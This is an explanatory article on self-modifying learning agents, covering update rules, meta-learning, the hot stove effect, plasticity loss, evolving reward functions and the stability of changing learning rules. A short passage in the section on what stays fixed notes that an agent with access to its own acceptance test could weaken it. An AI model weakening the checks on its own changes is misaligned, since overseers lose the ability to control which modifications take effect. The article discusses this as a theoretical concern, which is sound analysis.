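# Self-modifying agents and how changes to their learning rules shape later decisions

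## What makes an agent self-modifying?

A self-modifying agent is a program or machine that acts in an environment, learns from the results, and can change the rule by which it learns. In most learning systems, programmers choose the learning rule in advance, and experience changes what the system has learned but not the rule itself. When an agent can change its learning rule, each change may affect how it makes the next one.

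Researchers have built self-modifying agents for reinforcement-learning experiments since the 1990s, and theorists have worked out how a rational agent with access to its own code would behave. The newest examples are coding agents. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes agents that edit their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying large language model stays the same. These lines of work define self-modification differently because their authors mean different things by "policy", so a program may qualify under one definition but not another.

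### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by interacting with an environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, call the observation and reward together a percept, and the sequence of actions and percepts so far a history. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, formally a function from histories to actions.

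Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* illustrates the loop with an environment that poses arithmetic questions. The agent starts with no knowledge of the task, so it answers with random strings, each earning a reward of −1. After millions of turns it gives a correct answer by luck and receives +1. Billions of turns later it answers well, but it still explores, occasionally giving a wrong answer to test whether another reply would earn a higher reward. An agent that stopped exploring too early would collect no evidence about the replies it no longer tried.

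Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so many agents estimate the value of a situation, meaning the total reward they can expect from there on. In this total, they multiply a reward *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35. Everitt and colleagues use the usual notation, with V for the value of a history and Q for the value of taking a particular action after it.

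Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table of Q-value estimates, one for each pair of a state *s* and an action *a*. After each step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward and *s′* is the state that followed. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward its new target. If the entry is 0.5 and the target is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.55 and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.75. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next. In both algorithms, the formula is the update rule, the procedure that changes the policy based on experience. Numbers that control how the agent learns, such as α or the amount of exploration, are called meta-parameters.

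### Two equations and three kinds of learner

Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy (the Q-table, for instance) and φ for the parameters of the update rule (the learning rate, for instance). Let *d* stand for the data from one step, that is, the action and the percept that followed. A learner whose update rule can change then obeys two coupled equations:

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, \varphi_t, d_t)$$
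$$\varphi_{t+1} = G(\theta_t, \varphi_t, d_t)$$

The first equation describes ordinary learning, and the second describes changes in how the agent learns. The equations are coupled in both directions, because φ appears in the first and θ appears in the second. They are also linked less visibly through the data *d*, which depends on θ because the policy picked the action.

In the simplest learners, G does nothing and φ keeps its initial value. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes one that searches for short programs to steer an agent through a maze. Its policy is a table that holds, for each position in the program, the probability of each of nine instructions. Whenever the search finds a program that reaches the goal, the same fixed rule raises the probability *P* of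 every instruction in it to *P* + α(1 − *P*) and multiplies the probabilities of the alternatives by 1 − α. If all nine instructions start at 1/9 and α is 0.2, the successful instruction rises from 0.11 to 0.29 and each of the other eight falls to 0.09.

The experimenters tried every learning rate from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. The best rate for this learner was 0.32 when they reset its table at each change of goals, and 0.05 when it carried the table over. The learner had no way to find the right rate for itself, which is one practical reason to use a mutable update rule, meaning one that changes during the agent's life.

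A fixed outer loop can change an agent's learning rule. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It learns from labeled examples instead of rewards, but the same structure applies to agents that learn from rewards. At each step, the outer loop picks the update rule that scores highest on the available evidence, and the inner loop uses that rule to fit the classifier. The options might include plain gradient descent (a step in the direction that reduces the error fastest), a normalized version of it, or a step that also takes curvature into account. The list of options, the scoring method and the practice of picking the top scorer never change. Wang and colleagues warn that such a learner can overfit its choice of update rule to a small amount of evidence, and so do worse in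 the long run even when every rule on the list is sound.

A self-modifying policy contains its own update rule, so θ and φ are no longer separate. The second system that Schmidhuber and colleagues built in 1997 works this way. It runs on seven simple instructions, most of them for arithmetic, copying and jumping. Each cell of the program has its own probability distribution over these instructions. The machine draws an instruction from the current cell's distribution, draws its arguments from the cells that follow, executes the instruction and moves on. The policy is the table of all these distributions.

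One of the seven instructions, IncProb, raises a single entry of the table by 15 percent and then rescales that cell's distribution to sum to one. Suppose its arguments point to IncProb's own entry in some cell, where the probability is one in seven, or 0.143. One execution raises it to 0.161, so the machine is slightly more likely to modify itself again the next time it reaches that cell. Only IncProb can alter the table, and the table determines when IncProb runs and on which entries. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore see no built-in difference in such a system between learning, learning to learn, and any higher level.

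The frequency of IncProb rose sharply soon after the start of a run on increasingly difficult arithmetic functions and fell near the end, when little remained to learn. The paper presents the frequency plot as only a vague indication of how far the system used self-modification to learn how to modify itself, which it describes as quite difficult to find out.

### What stays fixed

Even in this system a good deal lies beyond the policy's reach: the meaning of the seven instructions, the 15 percent step, a floor of 0.001 under every probability, and the program that reads the table and carries out the draws. Something similar holds for every implementation, for a simple reason. Code does nothing until some mechanism runs it. If the interpreter is itself editable code, a further mechanism has to run the interpreter, and the chain ends in one that the agent does not rewrite. In terms of the equations,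 one can collect everything modifiable into a single state *s* and write

$$s_{t+1} = H(s_t, d_t)$$

where H carries no time index. The differences among the three kinds of learner are differences in how much of the learning procedure sits inside *s*.

Even the most ambitious designs rely on something the agent cannot change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. He stresses that none of its software is unmodifiable, but a hardwired transition function still carries its state from one cycle to the next. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let both the agent and its environment overwrite the agent's code, which an external, infinitely fast device then executes. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the external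 device and made the environment compute the agent. One of their illustrations is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule. The agent begins as a patch of cells and may later drift away from its original position, but the automaton's rule stays fixed.

Many systems also have a fixed acceptance test, which determines whether a change remains in force. The test is fixed because the designers chose to fix it, not because logic requires it. In the process Cai and colleagues study, the current agent writes candidate modifications after failures, and a validation rule admits a candidate only if the evidence supports a gain large enough to outweigh possible losses on tasks the agent already handled. The 1997 system uses the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that were not followed by faster reward intake. Its policy can postpone the test with an instruction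 but cannot change the criterion.

An agent with access to its own acceptance test could weaken it. Wang and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the test stays fixed or changes only in ways that preserve the limit it enforces. They note that this creates a regress, since whatever protects the test also needs protection, and they do not claim to have resolved it. The Gödel machine, by contrast, may replace its proof searcher and even its utility function, which scores outcomes, if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the current function.

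### Two definitions of self-modification

Schmidhuber calls all of a learner's modifiable components its policy, and any algorithm that modifies them a learning algorithm. A policy is self-modifying if it includes modifiable components of the learning algorithm itself. By this definition, tabular Q-learning with a constant learning rate is not self-modifying. It keeps changing its policy by updating a table of action values, but nothing in the table changes the update formula.

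Everitt and colleagues model self-modification through an agent's actions, each of which both affects the world and names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its current policy does not modify itself. The model uses names because a policy is a function of histories that themselves contain actions, so there are always more policies than actions, and some policies must go without a name. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a policy likewise maps each history to an action and a next policy, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses a nearly identical definition.

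Under this second convention, neither Q-learning nor SARSA modifies its policy. The table changes, so an agent may turn left in some state early on and right in the same state later. But the two choices follow different histories, and a single function from histories to actions can produce both, so one function covers the entire run. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a learner that switches between update rules, because it still defines a single map from histories to actions or updates. Alexander draws a similar distinction when he remarks that reading a book makes someone a different person in a sense, although nobody would call that designing a human being.

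The IncProb learner is clearly a self-modifying policy by Schmidhuber's definition, but the argument that exempts Q-learning would exempt it too. If we count the random draws as part of the input, the initial table and the history up to any later moment determine the table at that moment and the next action, so a single map describes the whole run, as it does for Q-learning.

However, the same argument applies to the Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues class as self-modifying because new source code makes it follow a different policy. The machine's initial code, on fixed hardware, also determines its response to every possible history. In their framework, it differs from Q-learning because of a modeling choice about whether to include the rewriting among the agent's actions. If a modeler listed IncProb as an action that names the next table, the 1997 learner would also be self-modifying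 in their sense.

From here on, "policy" means the rule in force at a given moment, and "self-modifying policy" means, as in Schmidhuber's work, a policy that contains its own update rule. These definitions make it easier to see how one change affects the way later changes are made, which the single-map description folds into one large function. The convention of Everitt and colleagues, which their theorems depend on, suits a different question, whether a rational agent would choose a successor that differs from itself.

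### How an update reaches the future

An update can affect what happens later in three ways. The most direct is by changing the agent's next action, since raising an instruction's entry in the table makes the agent more likely to choose that instruction the next time it uses the entry.

An agent's actions in turn determine the data it learns from. The 1997 maze learner shows this even though its update rule never changes. After a success, the altered table directs the search toward programs that resemble the successful one, and the next success can come only from a program the search tries. After the learner solved one particular goal in the experiment, the fixed rule, applied to skewed data, had made the table favor that solution so strongly that the next goal became harder to find.

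The third route changes how later updates are computed, and it requires an update rule that can itself change. Under a fixed rule, the new θ enters the next update only as an input. When φ changes, the same data produce a different update, as with the Q-table entry that moved to 0.55 under one learning rate and to 0.75 under another. In the coding agents that Cai and colleagues analyze, the adopted successor handles the later tasks and also writes the next round of modifications, so one edit can act through all three routes at once. Its effects can conflict. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update succeeds, but the probability of generating another acceptable modification then drops to zero.

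## How does one update change later decisions?

Even an agent with a fixed update rule can make an early mistake permanent. If a bad result makes it avoid an option, it stops collecting the data that could show the result was a fluke.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They showed that ordinary learning can make people and organizations seem to dislike risk and novelty even when they don't. A learner that repeats what has worked keeps choosing the options it overrates, so new results correct those estimates, but it stops choosing the options it underrates, so those estimates stay wrong. This affects risky options most because they more often start with a bad result.

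Slower learning, less precise learning and unreliable memory all reduce the bias, because each makes the learner slower to drop an option. But Denrell and March found that they also make the learner persist longer with options that really are poor.

The effect can persist even when an agent keeps exploring. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy, a standard algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average payoff so far but, with probability ε, picks at random. Suppose a safe option always pays 0 and a risky one pays a random amount between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. They proved that if ε shrinks toward zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring, the probability of choosing the safe option approaches one.

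Their proof tracks the running total of payoffs from the risky option. While the total is positive, the algorithm picks the risky option almost every round, so the total changes quickly. Once it is negative, the algorithm picks that option only when it explores, with probability ε/2 per round, so the total changes slowly. Each step is as likely to go up as down, so the total spends most of its time below zero, where it changes slowly.

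Haupt and Narayanan also proved that two corrections can remove the bias. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of the choice that produced it, which gives more weight to payoffs from unlikely choices. The other adds a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for options that have few trials. If the risky option is strictly better on average, even the uncorrected algorithm avoids it only for a time, because continued exploration eventually reveals its value.

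Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners that try a disappointing option less often without dropping it. A book chapter, *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), explains that even a rational algorithm can show the bias, because avoiding an option with a poor record may be the best choice on the evidence so far, though it also stops the algorithm from collecting better evidence.

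### A two-option example

An example constructed for illustration shows how much depends on the learning rate. An agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which it knows pays 0.5, and a risky option, which pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The risky option is worth 0.6 on average, and the agent's estimate *q* starts at exactly that value. The agent is greedy, meaning that it always picks the option with the higher estimate and never explores. After each try of the risky option, with payoff *r*, it updates the estimate:

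$$q \leftarrow q + \alpha(r - q)$$

After a failure *r* is 0, so the update multiplies *q* by 1 − α. With a fixed learning rate of 0.08, three failures at the start give:

- 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.552
- 0.552 × 0.92 = 0.508
- 0.508 × 0.92 = 0.467

Two failures leave the estimate just above 0.5, and a third lowers it below that. The agent then switches permanently to the safe option, because only trying the risky one could raise the estimate. The probability that the first three attempts all fail is 0.4³, or 0.064.

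Now the agent also changes its learning rate, α. At each step, it first multiplies α by 1 + 0.5|*r* − *q*|, so a larger surprise makes it learn faster, and then updates *q* with the new rate.

| | Prediction error | Learning rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| First failure | −0.6 | 0.08 × 1.3 = 0.104 | 0.6 × 0.896 = 0.538 |
| Second failure | −0.538 | 0.104 × 1.269 = 0.132 | 0.538 × 0.868 = 0.467 |

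Two failures at the start are now enough, and the probability of both is 0.4², or 0.16. The first failure lowered the estimate and made the agent react more strongly to the second.

A fixed rule can do the same, however. Two failures take a fixed-rate agent below 0.5 whenever

$$0.6(1-\alpha)^2 < 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \alpha > 1 - \sqrt{5/6} \approx 0.087$$

An agent with a fixed rate of 0.1 therefore leaves just as early. The two agents differ on other histories. After a success followed by two failures, the fixed-rate agent's estimate is 0.518 and it stays, while the changing-rate agent's estimate is 0.467 and it leaves. But an agent with a fixed rate of 0.13 leaves in both cases. To show that changing the rule made the difference, an experimenter would have to compare the changing-rate agent with an agent that uses the best fixed rate, not only with one that keeps the starting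 rate.

The two probabilities cover only the earliest point at which the agent could abandon the better option. With the rate fixed at 0.08, nine failures in a row bring the estimate below 0.5 even if it starts at 1. Such a run is bound to occur if the agent plays long enough, so the agent will eventually abandon the better option and lose 0.1 per round on average from then on. The changing rate in this example can only rise, so a practical version would need a ceiling.

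### When the data are there but the network cannot use them

The greedy agent would recover if someone made it try the risky option often enough. But a deep reinforcement learning agent, which uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates, can fail even when it has all the data it needs.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. In one version, they collected only 100 data points, updated the networks on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

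No practical system trains this way, but a milder version, in which an agent made nine updates per step instead of the usual one, also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave that agent's replay buffer to an identical agent with freshly initialized networks. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The stored data were good enough, so the fault lay in what early training had done to the first agent's networks, unlike in the hot stove effect, where the problem is missing data.

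Nikishin and colleagues called this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias. To counter it, they reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals but kept the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the average of the middle half of scores from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, which learns from images. For SPR, an agent that plays Atari games and is scored on a different scale, the figure rose from 0.38 to 0.48. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Emptying the buffer as well seriously hurt performance, so the benefit came from resetting the network while keeping the agent's past experience.

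In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied much longer training. They trained networks on a series of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, or worse, at every learning rate tested. The paper calls this declining ability to learn from new data "loss of plasticity", as distinct from forgetting old data.

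A second experiment added picture classes five at a time and compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was more accurate at first, but it began to lose plasticity after 40 classes, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5 percent lower. The experimenters chose the pictures in both experiments, so poor data collection cannot explain the decline.

Dohare and colleagues point out that the two causes are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns badly also gathers less informative data. They trained a simulated ant to walk with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and kept the environment constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and the remaining activity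 was less varied. The best results came from combining continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units at each step, with a slight penalty on large weights.

The formula for updating the weights stayed the same in all these runs, but each update also depends on the current weights. A unit that no longer responds to any input receives no correction, so the same formula and data then produce less learning than before. An agent's ability to learn can therefore change a great deal under a fixed update rule.

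Researchers still disagree about the cause. An earlier account of the picture experiments, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), suggested that the primacy bias could result from lost plasticity. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work has shifted from early overfitting to causes measurable inside the network, such as dead units, growing weights and less varied learned features. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to derive two causal mechanisms and proposes Sample Weight Decay to counter one of them, the weakening of the gradients that drive learning.

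Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the causal mechanisms of plasticity loss were still not clearly identified. They found that in PPO, how random the agent's actions are significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. If so, a setting that controls which data an agent collects also affects how well it can learn from them.

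An agent's performance can collapse for reasons other than a loss of plasticity. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three control tasks with varying noise in the observations and actions. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but help preserve plasticity on easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, however, the main problem was that agents learned their value estimates unstably, since they train these partly on their own earlier estimates. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise in the observations.

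### Learning rates that adapt

Other researchers have made part of the learning rule itself changeable. An early example is Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, which introduced Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD. The learner predicts a number from several inputs *x*ᵢ by multiplying each by a weight *w*ᵢ and adding the results. Its error δ is the correct answer minus the prediction. The ordinary method, least mean squares (LMS), changes each weight by αδ*x*ᵢ and uses the same learning rate α for every input. IDBD gives each input its own rate, written as *e* to the power βᵢ so that it always stays positive, and makes three updates after each example:

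$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \mu\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i$$
$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + e^{\beta_i}\,\delta\,x_i$$
$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,[\,1 - e^{\beta_i}x_i^2\,]^+ + e^{\beta_i}\,\delta\,x_i$$

The plus sign after the bracket means a negative value counts as zero. The quantity *h*ᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the new correction has the same sign as *h*ᵢ, the weight has been moving repeatedly in one direction, which suggests its steps are too small, so the learning rate goes up. If the signs differ, the weight has probably overshot, and the rate goes down. With μ at 0.1, *x*ᵢ at 1 and *h*ᵢ at 0.2, an error of 0.5 raises the rate by about 1 percent, and an error of −0.5 lowers it by about as much.

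Sutton derived the first equation by gradient descent on the learning rates themselves. The effect of βᵢ on the squared error runs mainly through the weight *w*ᵢ:

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_i}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 \approx \delta\,x_i\,\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial\beta_i}$$

The record *h*ᵢ approximates the last factor, which measures how much the weight would differ if its learning rate had been slightly higher.

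IDBD changes the weights and their learning rates, while μ and the three equations stay fixed. Sutton tested it against LMS, the fixed-rule control, on tasks in which the correct answers drift over time. IDBD made better predictions than LMS and found the optimal learning rates for these tasks. Finding the optimal rates is stronger evidence than beating one arbitrary fixed rate. But the learner was linear and received the correct answer after every example, whatever it predicted, so a hot stove effect could not arise. *TIDBD* (2018) extended the method to temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning.

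In reinforcement learning no one supplies the correct answer, so a method for adjusting meta-parameters needs another signal. Schweighofer and Doya used reward in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003). They let three meta-parameters vary: the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the discount factor. As *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) describes it, their method relies on a mid-term and a long-term running average of reward. The agent adds random noise ε to a meta-parameter and observes whether rewards rise. In simplified form, the baseline value *m* of each one follows

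$$m \leftarrow m + \mu\,(\bar r_{\text{mid}} - \bar r_{\text{long}})\,\varepsilon$$

When the noise has raised the learning rate, the baseline moves up if recent rewards are above the long-term average and down if they are below it. An unlucky stretch can move the baseline the wrong way, but the noise continues, so the agent keeps trying learning rates above and below it. The adjustment strength μ, the size of the noise and the lengths of the two averages are fixed.

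Schweighofer and Doya simulated a nonlinear control task and a decision task in which each choice affects the next situation. Their method robustly found appropriate meta-parameter values and adjusted them over time, in both constant and changing environments. These results do not establish that the agent received more reward than it would have with the best constant values, which is the comparison needed for the two-option example.

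### A reward function that changes

An agent can also change what it gets rewarded for. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated a small ecosystem of agents called Ents, which eat plants, reproduce and collect objects. All Ents share one policy, which PPO trains continuously on their combined experience. Each Ent's reward is a sum of seven parts, for food, offspring, pain and four kinds of exchangeable goods, including coins. Each part has a coefficient that sets how much it counts.

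Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), changes these coefficients when an Ent gives birth. For each part except pain, it compares the reward the mother has accumulated with the amount expected at her age. If she has more, her child inherits a slightly higher coefficient and a slightly higher expectation, and if she has less, both go down. Ents that have more children pass on more of these changes, so Bailey describes the process as a majority vote across the population.

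In the main test, coins were useless, but each one earned a reward of 0.3. Bailey steadily increased the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds, and runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds. Ents that kept collecting coins had too little time left to eat and reproduce.

| What could change | Fast increase | Slow increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% of 10 populations survived | 0% of 10 |
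| Policy | 0% of 10 | 0% of 10 |
| Policy and reward | 83% of 12 | 80% of 10 |
| Policy, reward and genes | 0% of 12 | 75% of 12 |

Learning with a fixed reward delayed extinction but did not prevent it. With the fast increase, populations lasted 7,925 seconds on average, compared with 5,020 when the policy was also fixed. With RULE, the average coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04 in the populations that survived. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food for them.

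The last row shows that more room for change can make things worse. The genes set traits such as body size and lifespan, and every population whose genes could change died out under the fast increase. Bailey suggests that harmful genetic variation reduced the population before RULE had time to respond. Under the slow increase, the surviving populations evolved smaller, shorter-lived bodies. Some of these populations grew very large and eventually collected nearly all the coins without collapsing.

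Bailey also made the objects directly helpful or harmful. When they gave energy and improved the chance of reproducing, the coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When they were poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived a weaker poison with a slow increase in supply, but none of 12 survived a stronger poison with a fast increase. Strength and speed changed together, so these results do not separate their effects. In a further test, the objects were new to the Ents and the coefficient started near zero. It rose to 1 for the helpful objects but stayed near zero for plain coins.

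Much of the learning process was still fixed, including PPO and its learning rate, the size of RULE's adjustments, the coefficient for pain and the list of things that could earn reward. Bailey's fixed-rule control, the learner with constant coefficients, failed every time, but it kept the reward for coins at 0.3. None of the six conditions Bailey tested fixed that reward near 0.03, the level RULE eventually reached, so a well-chosen constant might have worked too. Bailey's case for RULE is that a designer cannot know the right value in advance in an open environment.

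RULE cannot detect whether coins are harmful. In some family lines, a mother who happened to collect many coins passed on a higher coefficient, her descendants also collected many, and the coefficient rose above its starting value. But across the population, heavy collectors had fewer offspring, which lowered the average coefficient. Whether a small early difference spreads or dies out depends on which of these effects is stronger.

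## When does a small change to the learning rule grow?

Suppose two copies of an agent are identical except that one starts with a slightly higher learning rate. If the difference between them shrinks with every update, they end up learning in much the same way, but if it grows, they can become very different learners. Linear stability analysis, a standard method for studying systems that change step by step, gives a condition that separates the two cases.

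### The feedback gain

As before, θ stands for the parameters of the policy and φ for those of the update rule, and the functions F and G compute their next values. Let δθ and δφ be the differences between the two copies. While these are small, each difference after an update is approximately a weighted sum of the differences before it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta\theta_{t+1}\\ \delta\varphi_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}\partial F/\partial\theta & \partial F/\partial\varphi\\ \partial G/\partial\theta & \partial G/\partial\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta\theta_t\\ \delta\varphi_t\end{pmatrix}$$

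The square array of weights is the Jacobian. Each entry measures how much a small change in one quantity before an update changes another quantity after the update. The lower-left entry, for example, measures how a change in the policy affects the next update rule. Because the policy helps determine the data, the derivatives must also include the policy's effect through the data.

If the agent's state is a single number, so is the Jacobian, which is the feedback gain *g*. After *t* updates at a constant gain, a deviation δ₀ becomes δ₀*g*ᵗ, so it grows if *g* is above 1 and shrinks if *g* is between 0 and 1. After 100 updates, a deviation of 0.01 becomes about 1.3 at a gain of 1.05 and about 0.00006 at a gain of 0.95.

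Ordinary learning often has a gain below 1. Suppose two copies of a Q-table entry move toward the same fixed target with a learning rate of 0.1. Each update moves both copies a tenth of the way to the target, so the gap between them shrinks by a tenth and the gain is 0.9.

Changes to the learning rule follow a different pattern, which two Jacobians with made-up numbers illustrate:

$$\text{fixed rule: }\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{mutable rule: }\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.2&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

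Under the fixed rule, nothing alters φ, so an initial difference of 0.01 in φ stays at 0.01. It pushes the policies apart until their difference reaches 0.02, where the 10 percent that fades at each update equals the amount that φ adds. Under the mutable rule, a difference in φ would also fade by 10 percent per update on its own, but the policy now affects the rule too. If both differences are 0.01, each becomes 0.009 + 0.002 = 0.011 after one update, and both keep growing by 10 percent per update. This factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian, meaning the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches a deviation without changing its proportions. It serves as the feedback gain when the state has several parts. With cross effects of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the gain would be 0.95 and both differences would fade.

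The growth can be hard to spot early on. If the copies start with a difference of 0.01 in φ and none in θ, the difference in φ shrinks for the first three updates and exceeds its starting value only at the seventh. After 50 updates, both differences are about 0.59. If a higher θ instead lowers φ, so that one of the cross effects is −0.2, the differences oscillate and shrink by about 8 percent per update on average.

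In a real learning run, the Jacobian changes from one update to the next, and whether a deviation grows or shrinks depends on the product of all the Jacobians along the way. The eigenvalues of the individual Jacobians may not show which will happen. Suppose each odd update doubles any difference in φ, moves it into θ, and erases any earlier difference in θ, while each even update does the same with φ and θ swapped. Each Jacobian has only zero eigenvalues, yet a deviation that starts in φ quadruples every two updates.

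### Why the growth stops

The linear approximation holds only for small deviations, and in most systems the gain falls before a deviation gets very large. The learner that Schmidhuber and colleagues built in 1997 provides an example. Its IncProb instruction raises a probability *p* by 15 percent and rescales the distribution, which turns *p* into 1.15*p*/(1 + 0.15*p*). If IncProb keeps acting on the same entry, the feedback gain is the derivative of this expression:

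$$g(p) = \frac{1.15}{(1+0.15\,p)^2}$$

The gain is 1.10 at the starting probability of 0.143, so two copies with slightly different entries drift apart. The gain falls to 1 when *p* reaches about 0.48 and to 0.89 when *p* reaches 0.9, so the copies converge again as both probabilities approach 1, an effect called saturation.

Clipping produces a sharper version of the same effect. Once two copies of the two-option agent both reach the ceiling on their learning rate, their rates are identical, so the gain for a difference in learning rate is 0, although their estimates may still differ.

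Random variation can also turn growth into decay. Suppose the gain at each update is either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average gain is 1.05, but one update of each kind multiplies a deviation by only 0.9. After 50 of each, a deviation of 0.01 has shrunk to about 0.00005. Whether a deviation grows therefore depends on the average logarithm of the gain, known as the Lyapunov exponent, which is negative here. Noise that only adds the same random amounts to both copies of a linear system does not have this effect, because the gain stays the same. If each copy receives its own noise, new deviations keep appearing.

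A high gain means that two runs diverge, not that either improves. The two Q-table entries converge while both become more accurate. Two other agents might diverge while both get worse, or end up with very different parameters but earn the same reward.

### Mutation strengths that evolve

Evolution strategies, a family of search algorithms modeled on natural selection, contain a simple mutable update rule. Each individual consists of a candidate solution *x* and a mutation strength σ, which sets how far its offspring typically land from it. Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, recounts how the method developed. Rechenberg's original version raised σ by a set factor when more than a fifth of recent mutations were improvements and lowered it when fewer were. Schwefel replaced the set factor with a random one and made σ part of each individual's genome.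 In a basic version, an offspring gets

$$\sigma' = \sigma\,e^{\tau z}, \qquad x' = x + \sigma' n$$

where *z* is a random number from a normal distribution, *n* is a list of such numbers and τ is a constant. The factor *e*^(τ*z*) is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If τ is 0.2, about two-thirds of the factors lie between 0.82 and 1.22. The factor is always positive, so σ can become tiny but never reaches zero.

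Selection depends only on the quality of the solutions, but each surviving offspring keeps the mutation strength, σ, that produced it. So σ affects which offspring appear, their quality determines which values of σ survive, and those values shape the next offspring. Without selection, two lineages given the same random factors would keep the same ratio between their mutation strengths, so any systematic drift in σ must come from selection.

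On a smooth landscape, the loop can settle at a useful level. For the sphere function, a standard bowl-shaped test problem, *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (2024) derives a mutation strength that stays steady relative to the remaining distance to the bottom. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, but its predictions agreed satisfactorily with experiments.

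Rudolph analyzed an algorithm that keeps its current solution until it finds a strictly better one. It raises σ after every success and multiplies it by a constant below 1 after every failure. If the algorithm reaches a local optimum surrounded by worse solutions, only a long jump can find a better one. But each failure shrinks σ, which makes the next long jump less likely. Rudolph proved that the probability of escape shrinks so quickly that the algorithm may stay stuck even if it runs forever.

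Even with unlimited time, a mutation may never escape if the chance of escaping falls quickly enough with each failure. For example, if the first mutation has a 10 percent chance and each failure halves that chance, the probability of ever escaping is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. If the chance stayed at 10 percent per attempt, escape would be certain in the long run.

Rudolph's proof covers normal mutations and Cauchy mutations, which make long jumps far more often. It does not cover Schwefel's log-normal version, although he saw no obvious reason why algorithms that sometimes discard their best solution should behave differently. To guarantee escape, σ would have to shrink much more slowly, which would also slow the search for nearby optima. Alternatively, each generation could include one additional offspring drawn from a fixed Cauchy distribution, so that long jumps are always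 possible.

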